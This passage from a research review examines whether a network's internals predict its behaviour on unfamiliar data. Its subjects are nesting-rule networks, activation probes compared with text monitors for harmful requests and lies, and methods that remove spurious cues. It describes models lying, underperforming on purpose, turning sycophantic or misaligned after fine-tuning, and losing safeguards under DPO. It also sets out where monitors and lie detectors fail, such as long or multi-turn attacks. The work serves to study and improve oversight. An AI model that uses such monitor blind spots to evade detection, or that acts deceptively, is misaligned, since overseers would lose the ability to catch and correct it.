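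Networks with a hierarchical head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. The training plan explains part of this, since one-layer networks never had such heads and never learned to check nesting. But the heads also helped distinguish networks with the same number of layers and the same weight decay. In every such group where behavior varied widely, the median network without a hierarchical head scored no higher on nesting than the bottom quarter of those with one. This is evidence that examining a network's internals can improve a forecast based on the training plan, although the study compares groups of networks and does not score forecasts for individual ones. Someone who thought to test a few strings like "())(" could also have observed directly whether a network checked nesting.

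### Do the predictive heads carry out the rule?

Li and colleagues then tested whether the networks relied on these heads by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, a form of ablation (removing or disabling part of a network). Most hierarchical heads were either negative-depth detectors, which attend most to parentheses at negative depth, or sign-matching heads, which attend to parentheses whose depth has the same sign as the depth at the end of the string.

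After ablation, networks with negative-depth detectors became worse at rejecting the test strings, as expected if those heads help to check nesting. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at rejecting them, so those heads seemed to work against the nesting rule even though they were associated with it. The ablation flattened all attention at once, which could have disrupted other heads too, but changing one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

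This finding depends on how the heads are labeled. The researchers had labeled them by their behavior on the test strings, which a forecaster would not yet have seen. When they instead used behavior on familiar strings, which a forecaster could have observed, ablating either type of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. Both types therefore mostly supported the rule.

The two ways of labeling disagree because heads can change roles. Of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings, 23% were not hierarchical on the test strings. A quarter of the sign-matching heads became negative-depth detectors. An accurate description of a head's role on familiar strings would have been wrong for many heads on the test strings, even though the presence of such heads still helped predict the network's behavior.

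The effects of ablation on familiar strings also poorly predicted its effects on the test strings, with a correlation of 0.24. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average but often had large effects on the test strings. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that can replace the ablated attention on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

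### Which inputs, or which network?

Huang and colleagues asked which inputs a single model gets wrong. The mechanism behind the model's correct answers works on some questions but not others, so a feature that the model uses to produce the answer predicts correctness more reliably than one that merely accompanies correct answers.

Li and colleagues asked which rule each of many networks had learned. By the time a forecaster measures the heads on familiar strings, training has already fixed how each network will treat unfamiliar ones. A head can therefore be a useful sign that a network learned the nesting rule even if the head plays no part in carrying out that rule, provided that training runs that produce the head also tend to produce the rule. Woodward's barometer is similarly a useful sign of storms even though it doesn't cause them.

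A forecast based on a non-causal feature can fail on new inputs, because they can break the link between that feature and a correct answer. New inputs cannot break the link between a head already measured on familiar strings and the rule the network learned, but that link might not hold in networks with a different design or different training data.

### Causal features in models that judge code

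The closest follow-up to the first study partly supports it. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open-weight models write programs and then judge, with a single "yes" or "no", whether each program was correct. They located a variable for the verdict by swapping activations and tried to predict when the verdict was right. The table gives the AUROC for test programs in the same language as the forecaster's training examples and for those in a different language. The languages were Python, C++ and Java.

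| Method | Qwen3-Coder-30B, same language | Qwen3-Coder-30B, new language | gpt-oss-20b, same language | gpt-oss-20b, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on the full activations | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the ordinary probe and the causal methods did equally well before the language changed, but the causal methods' scores fell much less afterward. Value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by 0.042 on average, with a margin of error of 0.021. It used only six numbers per program, but this simplicity alone doesn't explain its performance, because probes on six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61, while the learned directions scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

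For gpt-oss, neither causal method significantly outperformed the others. The advantage also disappeared for Qwen3-Coder when the methods had to predict whether the program worked rather than the model's verdict. No method reliably predicted verdicts across different kinds of programming task. When Campos and colleagues fitted value probing to Qwen3-Coder's verdicts on contest puzzles and applied it to practical tasks that use software libraries, it scored 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

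To be useful for forecasting, a variable must not only control the answer but also differ between the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the located variable changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but value probing there scored only 0.52 to 0.58 after the change of language, no better than with random directions. Huang and colleagues had found a milder version of this. Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but not once that accuracy approached 100%. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

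Much of the success with Qwen3-Coder came from recognizing problems on which its verdicts were unreliable. When the researchers compared only programs written for the same problem, the ordinary probe and both causal methods had an AUROC of about 0.62. A language model that reads the problem would be a useful baseline, since it might estimate the difficulty without any activations. Checking whether several sampled programs agree was close to guessing at predicting which contest puzzles Qwen3-Coder would solve, though it was about as good as the other methods on the practical tasks.

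### Follow-ups that compare models

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, study a question like Li and colleagues' without identifying any mechanism. They compare their approach to measuring cholesterol, which doctors used to assess heart disease risk before they understood the biology. Their markers describe the shape of the cloud of activations a network produces for images of one class. They tested the markers on 20 image-classifier designs, each with an older and a newer set of published weights. The newer weights were more accurate on familiar images. But where the older weights scored higher on two markers, effective dimension and utility, they also performed better on new datasets. Those tests retrained the last layer to recognize new classes, so they measured how useful the network's features were, not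 how the unchanged network would behave.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, found a large advantage for a measure based on causal structure. They extract the circuit that a classifier uses for each class and compare these circuits across visual styles. Their score is

average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits.

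If same-class circuits have an average similarity of 0.8 and different-class circuits 0.3, the score is the difference, 0.5. A high score means that the classifier uses similar circuits to recognize a class across styles, and different circuits for different classes. Across 48 classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style held out from training, compared with 0.58 for the best measure based on activation similarity.

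A marker can therefore help rank networks without being causal, but causal structure may still make a better marker. Much of the 0.88 may come from separating strong designs from weak ones, since the 48 classifiers ranged from simple networks to vision transformers, and that would make the result less impressive. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing networks with the same number of layers and the same weight decay.

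The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), is a competition to predict whether a model that solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will still be right on most altered versions of it. Entrants receive the problem, the model and the type of change, such as new numbers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In early trials on one model, a probe on activations was right 58.37% of the time (±7.5 points) and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69.23% of the time (±10.13 points), so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The planned test set has about 240 cases but only 30 different problems, so small differences between entrants will also be hard to interpret. The organizers scheduled the final results for December 2026.

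### When there is only one model to judge

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually has only that model to judge. Huang and colleagues' approach suits a single model, but it requires a task whose mechanism researchers at least partly know and a set of questions that the model is known to answer correctly. Even then, a low score shows only that the known mechanism is not working properly. Suppose researchers found a variable in a CoinRun agent that represented the coin's position, and showed that it controlled the agent's moves in training levels. If the variable lost its influence in a new level, they could expect the agent to stop seeking the coin, but would not know whether the agent would go to the wall, run right or get stuck.

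Li and colleagues' approach could suggest which alternative rule to expect, but it requires a population of similar networks whose behavior after the shift is already known. Suppose half the networks in such a population follow the nesting rule, and 80% of those and 20% of the others have a hierarchical head. A new network from the same population with such a head has an 80% chance of following the rule. If the new network instead comes from a population where only one in ten follows the rule, the chance falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, even if the 80% and 20% rates stay the same.

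The developer could create a population by training many small models or by fine-tuning the same model repeatedly with different random seeds. Repeated fine-tuning would produce models more like the developer's own, but it would not show how that model might have turned out with different pretraining. Small models are cheaper to train, but Li and colleagues warn that the attention patterns they found may matter less in large ones. A developer who used small models would have to extrapolate from them to the large model, as well as from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones.

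## Activation probes against black-box monitors when the data shift

Probes on causal variables require researchers to know at least part of the mechanism. Most probes in practical use are built without that knowledge, by fitting a classifier to the model's activations on examples of a worrying behavior. The main alternative is a black-box monitor, usually another language model, which reads only text. Comparing the two on unfamiliar data is a rough test of whether internal evidence adds anything to the behavioral record, because most of these classifiers judge an existing message or reply rather than predict one.

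### How a probe learns the wrong thing

A linear probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b, which it converts into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Training starts with w and b at zero. For each example with label y (1 for a lie, 0 for an honest reply), training adds a small multiple of (y − p)·x to w. The weights therefore shift toward whatever separates the two groups of activations, whether that is dishonesty, topic or tone.

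Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest reply, and the second is +3 for a casual style and −3 for a formal one. In the training data, every lie is casual and every honest reply is formal, so every weight update is a multiple of (1, 3). The learned weights are therefore proportional to (1, 3), with b = 0.

| Reply | In training? | Activation | Score | Verdict |
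|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual lie | yes | (1, 3) | 10 | lie |
| Formal honest reply | yes | (−1, −3) | −10 | honest |
| Formal lie | no | (1, −3) | −8 | honest |
| Casual honest reply | no | (−1, 3) | 8 | lie |

The probe classifies every training example correctly. If all four kinds of reply are equally common in new data, its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. Its AUROC is still 0.75, because it misranks only one of the four pairings of a lie with an honest reply, that of a formal lie with a casual honest reply. If the new data contain only those two kinds, the AUROC is zero. Weights of (1, 0) would have classified every reply correctly, because the first coordinate tracks lying in both the training data and the new data.

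Real probes can fail in the same way. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B with answers in which truth and obedience conflicted. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the true answer "(13)" with the obedient answer "[11]". All but one of the probes tended to rank the true answers below the false ones, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0.96 here but did badly on most of the other tests.

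They also placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play a character such as a flat-earther. One probe, which reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell to 0.33 on this test. It had scored 0.90 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, a setup in which the instruction alone revealed the label. A new linear probe reached 0.98 on the harder version. Its training data included questions where the model was instructed to answer wrongly, so following instructions no longer always meant telling the truth. The study did not include a text-reading monitor, though a reader who knows that 7 + 6 = 13 could have passed the first test without activations.

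A probe must also combine activations from many tokens. Averaging them can hide a short harmful passage. If 10 tokens score +5 and 990 score −1, the average is −0.94. Taking the maximum gives +5, but it also lets a single misleading word trigger an alarm. Attention pooling is a compromise that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily:

score = Σ_j α_j·(v·x_j), where α_j = e^(q·x_j)/Σ_k e^(q·x_k).

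The learned vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what its activation contributes.

### Monitoring what users ask for

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. The six test sets were quite different from these and included medical notes, mental health posts and attempts to provoke harmful replies. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as text monitors built on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

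Larger text monitors did better. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. One of the strongest monitors was Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to classify the text. The probe's errors therefore do not show that the model lacked the information, since the same model could use it when prompted. The monitors did not reason before answering, so text monitors could do better than these results.

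The probe needed about a millionth of the computing power of the large monitors, because the model being monitored had already computed the activations. Fine-tuning the probe on a few dozen examples from the target setting improved it considerably, and with more examples it overtook the prompted Llama. However, McKenzie and colleagues did not give the text monitors the same examples. GPT-4o had also assigned the labels by reading the text, so a high-stakes conversation was by definition one that a text reader could recognize. The probe also responded to surface cues, classifying a harmless question about using "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

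Google DeepMind faced a harder shift when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on shifted data that included prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The text monitors were Gemini models given a fixed instruction and the same user prompts. They had no reasoning to read because they judged requests, not replies. The table gives some of the results. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

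| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, short prompts only | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
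| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% | 6.18% |

The averaged probe missed nearly every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic above. The rolling probe averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest result. This fixed most of the problem without long training prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. One of the probes had an overall error of 2.50%, worse than Flash and Pro, although Kramár and colleagues write that it outperforms all the language models. Given the wide error bars, the best probes and the best text monitors are about equal.

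The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. The rolling probe missed fewer known jailbreaks (standard tricks for getting around safeguards) than Flash did, 2.41% compared with 8.74%, but it missed more attacks spread over several messages, 26.25% compared with 13.51%. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8%, to Flash, the combination cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. It also had a lower error than either alone, though the improvement was within the margin of error.

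### Detecting lies

In both studies the harmful content was in the text. Lies are a more promising case for internal evidence, because the text of a false statement does not show whether the model believes it. But *Still no lie detector for language models* reported that two early methods for reading a model's beliefs from its activations failed to generalize in very basic ways.

A 2025 probe from Apollo Research looked much better, catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting the error lowered the figure to 73.2%. The paper then compared two probes with a text monitor on two kinds of lie. Some models lied because a prompt told them to, while others had been fine-tuned to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it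 when asked.

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies. As in the two-coordinate example, the probes could still partly rank lies above honest replies, but their cutoffs, which the researchers had set so that each probe flagged 1% of ordinary replies, were no longer in the right place.

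The text monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had two large advantages. It could read the models' reasoning, whereas the Apollo probe used only activations from the visible reply. Cooney and colleagues had also discarded transcripts whose reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief, so the reasoning that remained always contained the evidence. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch models that lie without writing down that they are doing so. Text monitoring also meant running a frontier model on every transcript, while the probes needed only the subject model's activations and, for one of them, an extra question.

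The comparison in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) favors activations, because its text classifier received only a compressed count of the tokens in the question and reply. A language model would get far more information from reading them. On lies like those in training, adding activations from one layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Some of that gain may have come from traces of the system prompt in the activations, since the prompt told the model to lie and the text classifier did not see it. All the classifiers were tiny, with at most about 30,000 parameters.

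The advantage largely disappeared on new kinds of lie. With the most training data and access to every layer, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on the others. Llama's probe scored 0.49 on one kind, in which a model changes its answer because the user seems dangerous. On unfamiliar lies, more training data slightly lowered the average score, and a summary of the reply's token probabilities did better than the activations.

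### A contest with stronger text readers

Aletheia's Quest, a competition in July 2026, let teams enter lie detectors with or without access to the models' internals. The models had 27 to 120 billion parameters, and the permitted text monitor, Qwen 3.5 9B, was much smaller. EleutherAI, a research group that led the competition for most of the month, published its results on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The table gives average AUROCs across three model families.

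| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers' text monitor | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organizers' best probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

EleutherAI's text method ran the small monitor four times per conversation. The monitor answered the question itself, rewrote the suspect reply as a list of claims, and judged those claims twice, with the answer options reordered the second time. This better prompting raised the score of the organizers' monitor by 0.168, and access to the model's internals added another 0.019. The smaller gain came partly from showing each model its own conversation and measuring how strongly it favored "no" over "yes" when asked whether the reply was honest. The team used a linear probe only for conversations that involved tools and contained no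 claims to check. All five linear probes they later tested on a wider collection of lies ranked honest replies above lies on at least one dataset.

Another of their experiments helps explain why the text monitor did so well. They chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then gave every question the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Nothing in the replies showed which were lies, but three monitors still had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the monitor itself could answer a question predicted the lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from similar texts, so one model's knowledge is a fair guide to another's. That shortcut wouldn't help detect a goal that only the monitored model had learned.

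Text classifiers can also learn cues that don't carry over to new data. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognize their own lies from transcripts. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, describes a detector that used numerical summaries of text. It caught 89% of cases of deliberate underperformance when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same one, because it had learned to recognize which model wrote the text.

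Narrow training data therefore seem to be a problem for both kinds of classifier. A large prompted model avoids this problem because it was not fitted to a particular set of lies. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, with a simple prompt, had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Some of their transcripts included explicit instructions to lie, which made those cases easy for a monitor that could read the whole conversation.

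### Do more interpretable features generalize better?

A sparse autoencoder might protect a probe from such mistakes. If its features correspond to recognizable concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might have to rely on something like "deception" rather than a blend of topic and tone. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested the general idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification datasets, under conditions that included scarce data, wrong labels and distribution shift. Probes on autoencoder features outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results.

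Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more direct failure of sparse autoencoders the same year. An ordinary linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar data. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

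These results count against using current autoencoders as ready-made classifiers. They do not show that interpretable features are useless, because a restricted probe can only do well if the dictionary contains the right feature. Some evidence also points the other way. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tillman and Mossing in which some probes on GPT-4o, including autoencoder-based ones, outperformed prompting. They suggest that the shifts in that study were smaller and that their own text monitors had better prompts.

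Another change of representation, described in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), has given better results. The paper's probes use anchors, a shared set of reference examples. When the data changed from MATH to GSM8K, two collections of mathematics problems, these probes had an AUROC of 75.3 out of 100, compared with 63.0 for standard probes. On a test of harmful content, the two kinds of probe performed about equally well.

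### Forecasts before the first answer token

A monitor that sees only the prompt has to make a forecast. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, try to predict what a model's activations will be while it answers. They sampled four answers from Qwen3.5-9B to each of 500,000 prompts and averaged one layer's activations over the tokens of each answer. A second network, the metamodel, learned to predict the mean of these averages from the activations that Qwen had computed while reading the prompt. Its score is

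R² = 1 − Σ|predicted − actual|²/Σ|actual − overall mean|²,

where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than making the same prediction for every prompt.

One nonlinear metamodel scored 0.874 on new prompts from the same collection. Without further training, it scored 0.731 on WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that bring out unexpected behavior, and 0.684 on an instruction-following test. A linear version scored 0.784, 0.610 and 0.500 on the same three tests. The forecasts were less accurate when the prompts changed, but remained far better than a constant prediction.

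Predicting activations is useful here only if it helps to predict behavior. He and Jiralerspong trained probes to recognize behaviors such as deception from the activations of real answers, then applied them to the predicted activations. The baseline probe predicted behavior directly from the prompt's activations. The nonlinear metamodel did better than the baseline in all four groups of behavior, though some of the gains were small. They had added WeirdChat prompts to the training data for this test, so it does not show that the gains survive a shift in the data. The baseline also used activations, so the test does not show whether a language model given the text of the prompt would have done as well.

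Another experiment in the same study comes closer to answering that question. When the metamodel used prompt activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, it predicted Qwen3.5's answer activations with an R² of 0.806, compared with 0.856 when it used Qwen3.5's own prompt activations. For Gemma 4, the figures were 0.819 and 0.846. Qwen2.5 had access only to the text of the prompt, so an outsider with another model and a record of the target's past answer activations could predict most of what the metamodel could predict from the target's own prompt activations.

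### Prediction without a mechanism

Like the behavioral patterns it competes with, a probe is a regularity fitted to data, but its inputs are activations. If it beats a strong text monitor on unfamiliar data, internal evidence has improved prediction, but that would not show that anyone understands how the network produces the behavior. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) likewise treats a gain from internal access as limited predictive value, not as evidence that the probe has found a causal state.

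Whether a probe has found a mechanism or relies on a confounder such as style matters most when conditions change. The probe in the two-coordinate example gives a formal lie a score of −8, which looks nearly as certain as its correct verdicts, so the reliance on style can't be detected from the score. Interventions along the probe's direction could help show whether it has found a mechanism, if they include inputs where the likely confounders favor the wrong verdict.

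Most of the probes that lost to text monitors here did not test any proposed mechanism, so their losses are not evidence against mechanistic forecasting. The losses do make it hard to justify using ordinary probes as the only safeguard against unfamiliar failures. A probe also depends on the particular model weights it was fitted to. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines whether a fixed probe remains valid after the model changes. Monitors that read only prompts and outputs do not have this problem in the same form. Developers who rely on probes may therefore have to recheck them after every update, even if the users and their requests stay the same.

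## Finding and removing reliance on spurious cues

A network can learn to rely on a spurious cue, just as a probe can learn to rely on style, because the cue correlates with the right answer in the training data. Someone who finds the cue inside the network can predict that the network will fail where that correlation breaks down. They can test this prediction by removing the part of the network that they think uses the cue. If they have found the right part, performance should improve where the cue misleads and suffer little elsewhere.

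### Two classifiers that always agree

The problem is hardest when the cue and the intended property always occur together in the training data. Suppose two classifiers are trained on biographies of professors and nurses, in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. One learns to recognize profession and the other learns to recognize gender. Both give the same label to every biography that fits this pattern, so more labeled examples of the same kind can't show which classifier is which.

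The coin network and the wall network from earlier are such a pair, and they also show that removing a cue helps only if the network has learned something about the intended property. With the coin at −1 and the wall at +1, the wall network goes to the wall. If we delete its wall term, only 0.1·coin is left, so the output is −0.1 and the agent goes to the coin. If the coin's weight had been zero, nothing useful would be left.

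### Nurses and professors

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses in real biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were male and all the nurses were female, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. Marks and colleagues then looked for the features behind the classifier's answers.

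1. Break the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders, and keep whatever these miss (about 1% to 15% of the variance) as an error term.
2. Estimate from gradients how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero, much as in OpenAI's attribution method described earlier. For more accuracy, the researchers used gradients at ten points between the feature's activation and zero.
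3. Add up each feature's effects within a biography, average over biographies, and keep the features with large effects.

This left a circuit of 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the texts that activated it most strongly and checked which words became more or less likely without it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as one that promotes female-associated language in biographies of women. They set these 55 to zero, a method they call SHIFT, and optionally retrained the classifier on the original biographies.

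The table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which would be 50% if the classifier ignored gender. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Method | Uses balanced labels? | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
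|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | no | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Probe restricted to chosen concepts | no | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | no | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | no | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | yes | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with balanced labels | yes | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
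| Training on balanced labels | yes | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The features implied that the classifier would fail on male nurses and female professors, and it did. After the repair and retraining, it was about as accurate as one trained on balanced labels, even though none of its own labeled examples separated gender from profession. Choosing features by human judgment also worked at least as well as choosing them with the balanced labels. The method required readable features, and the researchers gave up on a version that used individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

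This is less impressive as a forecast. Anyone who noticed that all the nurses were women could have predicted the same failure without looking inside the network, and the researchers had introduced the cue themselves. Gender is also easy to recognize in a feature. Marks and colleagues mention a harder case, in which a model's training rewards fit both "desirable behavior" and "whatever the overseer approves of". A feature for "true" and one for "true according to the overseer" might be active on nearly the same texts, so a person reading those texts could not tell which to remove.

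A repair is better evidence if removing other features doesn't work as well. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes such a control on ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. Blocking features related to artifacts in the data improved its predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The improvement therefore did not come from just having fewer features.

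### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the cue. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop a language model from learning it. Researchers choose directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept. At every step of fine-tuning, they replace the activations a with

a_new = a − VVᵀa,

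where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted ones. If a = (3, 4) and V picks out the second coordinate, a_new = (3, 0). Later layers never receive the second coordinate, so training cannot teach them to use it there. The finished model runs without this change.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) later tested the method by removing five directions at the middle layer to try to prevent the biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. This reduced the biases modestly, but substantial ones remained in every model, possibly because the network can still carry the same information along other directions or in other layers.

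Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, raise two objections to removing a concept in this way. Someone has to know which concept to remove, and the model may also need that concept for the task. Their method, GRASP, starts with an ordinary fine-tuning run. For each weight matrix that training adjusts, they find the single pair of input and output directions, v and u, that accounts for most of the change. They then discard that run and start again, removing this component from every gradient g:

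g_new = g − (uᵀgv)·uvᵀ.

The model can still use whatever it already represented along these directions, but training can't strengthen its reliance on them. The method assumes that a spurious trait, such as a malicious persona, pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in different ways. If so, the largest shared change probably comes from the trait. If the task is simple and uniform, the largest change could come from the task, so the researchers suggest inspecting the directions before removing them.

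GRASP eliminated misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code and kept 98% of the model's gain on the task. In a much smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. It also more than halved the rightward political drift that followed training on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. These results show that developers can remove a cue without identifying it first. This is useful for repair but helps little with forecasting, because the first fine-tuning run has already produced the bad behavior, and testing that model would reveal it.

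*BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocked 20 autoencoder features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment. Blocking random features had no effect, and blocking the 20 whose activation had changed most in an earlier misaligned model only partly reduced misalignment. Blocking features that had also passed causal tests worked much better. As with the features that OpenAI's team found in GPT-4o, a large change in activation was not enough to show that a feature caused the behavior.

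### Reading preference data before training on it

Bhalla and colleagues apply the same idea to preference data, which pair a chosen answer with a rejected one. They studied Dolci, a public dataset used to train the Olmo models, with about 260,000 usable pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The model may also learn whatever else distinguishes the chosen answers, so the researchers wanted to list those differences.

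They grouped autoencoder features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. A feature counts as present in an answer if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens. For each pair of answers and each cluster,

u = (features present in the chosen answer − features present in the rejected answer)/(features in the cluster).

If three of a cluster's four features are present in the chosen answer and one is present in the rejected answer, u = 0.5. The researchers then compared the average u within each group of similar pairs to the average elsewhere. A large positive difference suggests that training on these pairs leads the model to express the concept more. In a second version of the analysis, they started from the prompts and examined what the data reward in a particular context, such as questions about physics.

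To check these forecasts, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and measured how the features in its answers changed. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes for the first kind of forecast (R² = 0.9) and 58% for the second. The second kind is harder because many of the contexts make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the check shows only that the method can predict the effects of training on familiar prompts. The predictions and outcomes also used the same kind of features, and changes in those features may not correspond to changes that a user would notice.

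The forecast about safety had a more demanding test. The analysis found groups of pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, which suggested that training would weaken the model's safeguards. On separate benchmarks, models did resist jailbreaks less well after DPO, and the same happened in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. DPO also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, so part of the change may be a general tendency to refuse less rather than something learned specifically about harmful requests.

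Four narrower forecasts also correctly predicted the direction of change. After training, the model was more sycophantic about speculative physics, wrote more questionable fan fiction, recognized test questions more often, and invented more links when asked about sensitive topics. The researchers chose these examples because they were particularly striking, so they don't show how often the method is wrong. The team also didn't compare its forecasts with those of a language model that had only read the pairs.

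The repairs are a second test. The researchers filtered the data, changed the prompts, altered activations during training, or subtracted a concept's score s from the reward r:

r_new = r − λs.

Subtracting λ times the compliance score from the reward was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests. But it can reverse the preference in the data as well as cancel it. Suppose the chosen answer has a reward 1 higher than the rejected one and a compliance score 0.8 higher. With λ = 1, the gap in reward falls to 0.2. With λ = 2, it becomes −0.6, and training favors the answer that refuses. An increase in refusals after subtraction therefore doesn't prove that the suspicious pairs caused the original problem. Filtering out those pairs and retraining is a more direct test, and its results were less consistent across the four models.

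In other repairs, the concepts were hard to separate. Targeting one formatting habit, such as bold text, usually changed others, such as emojis and tables. The best repair reduced each of the four narrower behaviors on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Earlier explanation methods were bad at revealing reliance on a spurious cue that the user did not already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers on hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They gave the images of one class a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A classifier counted as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

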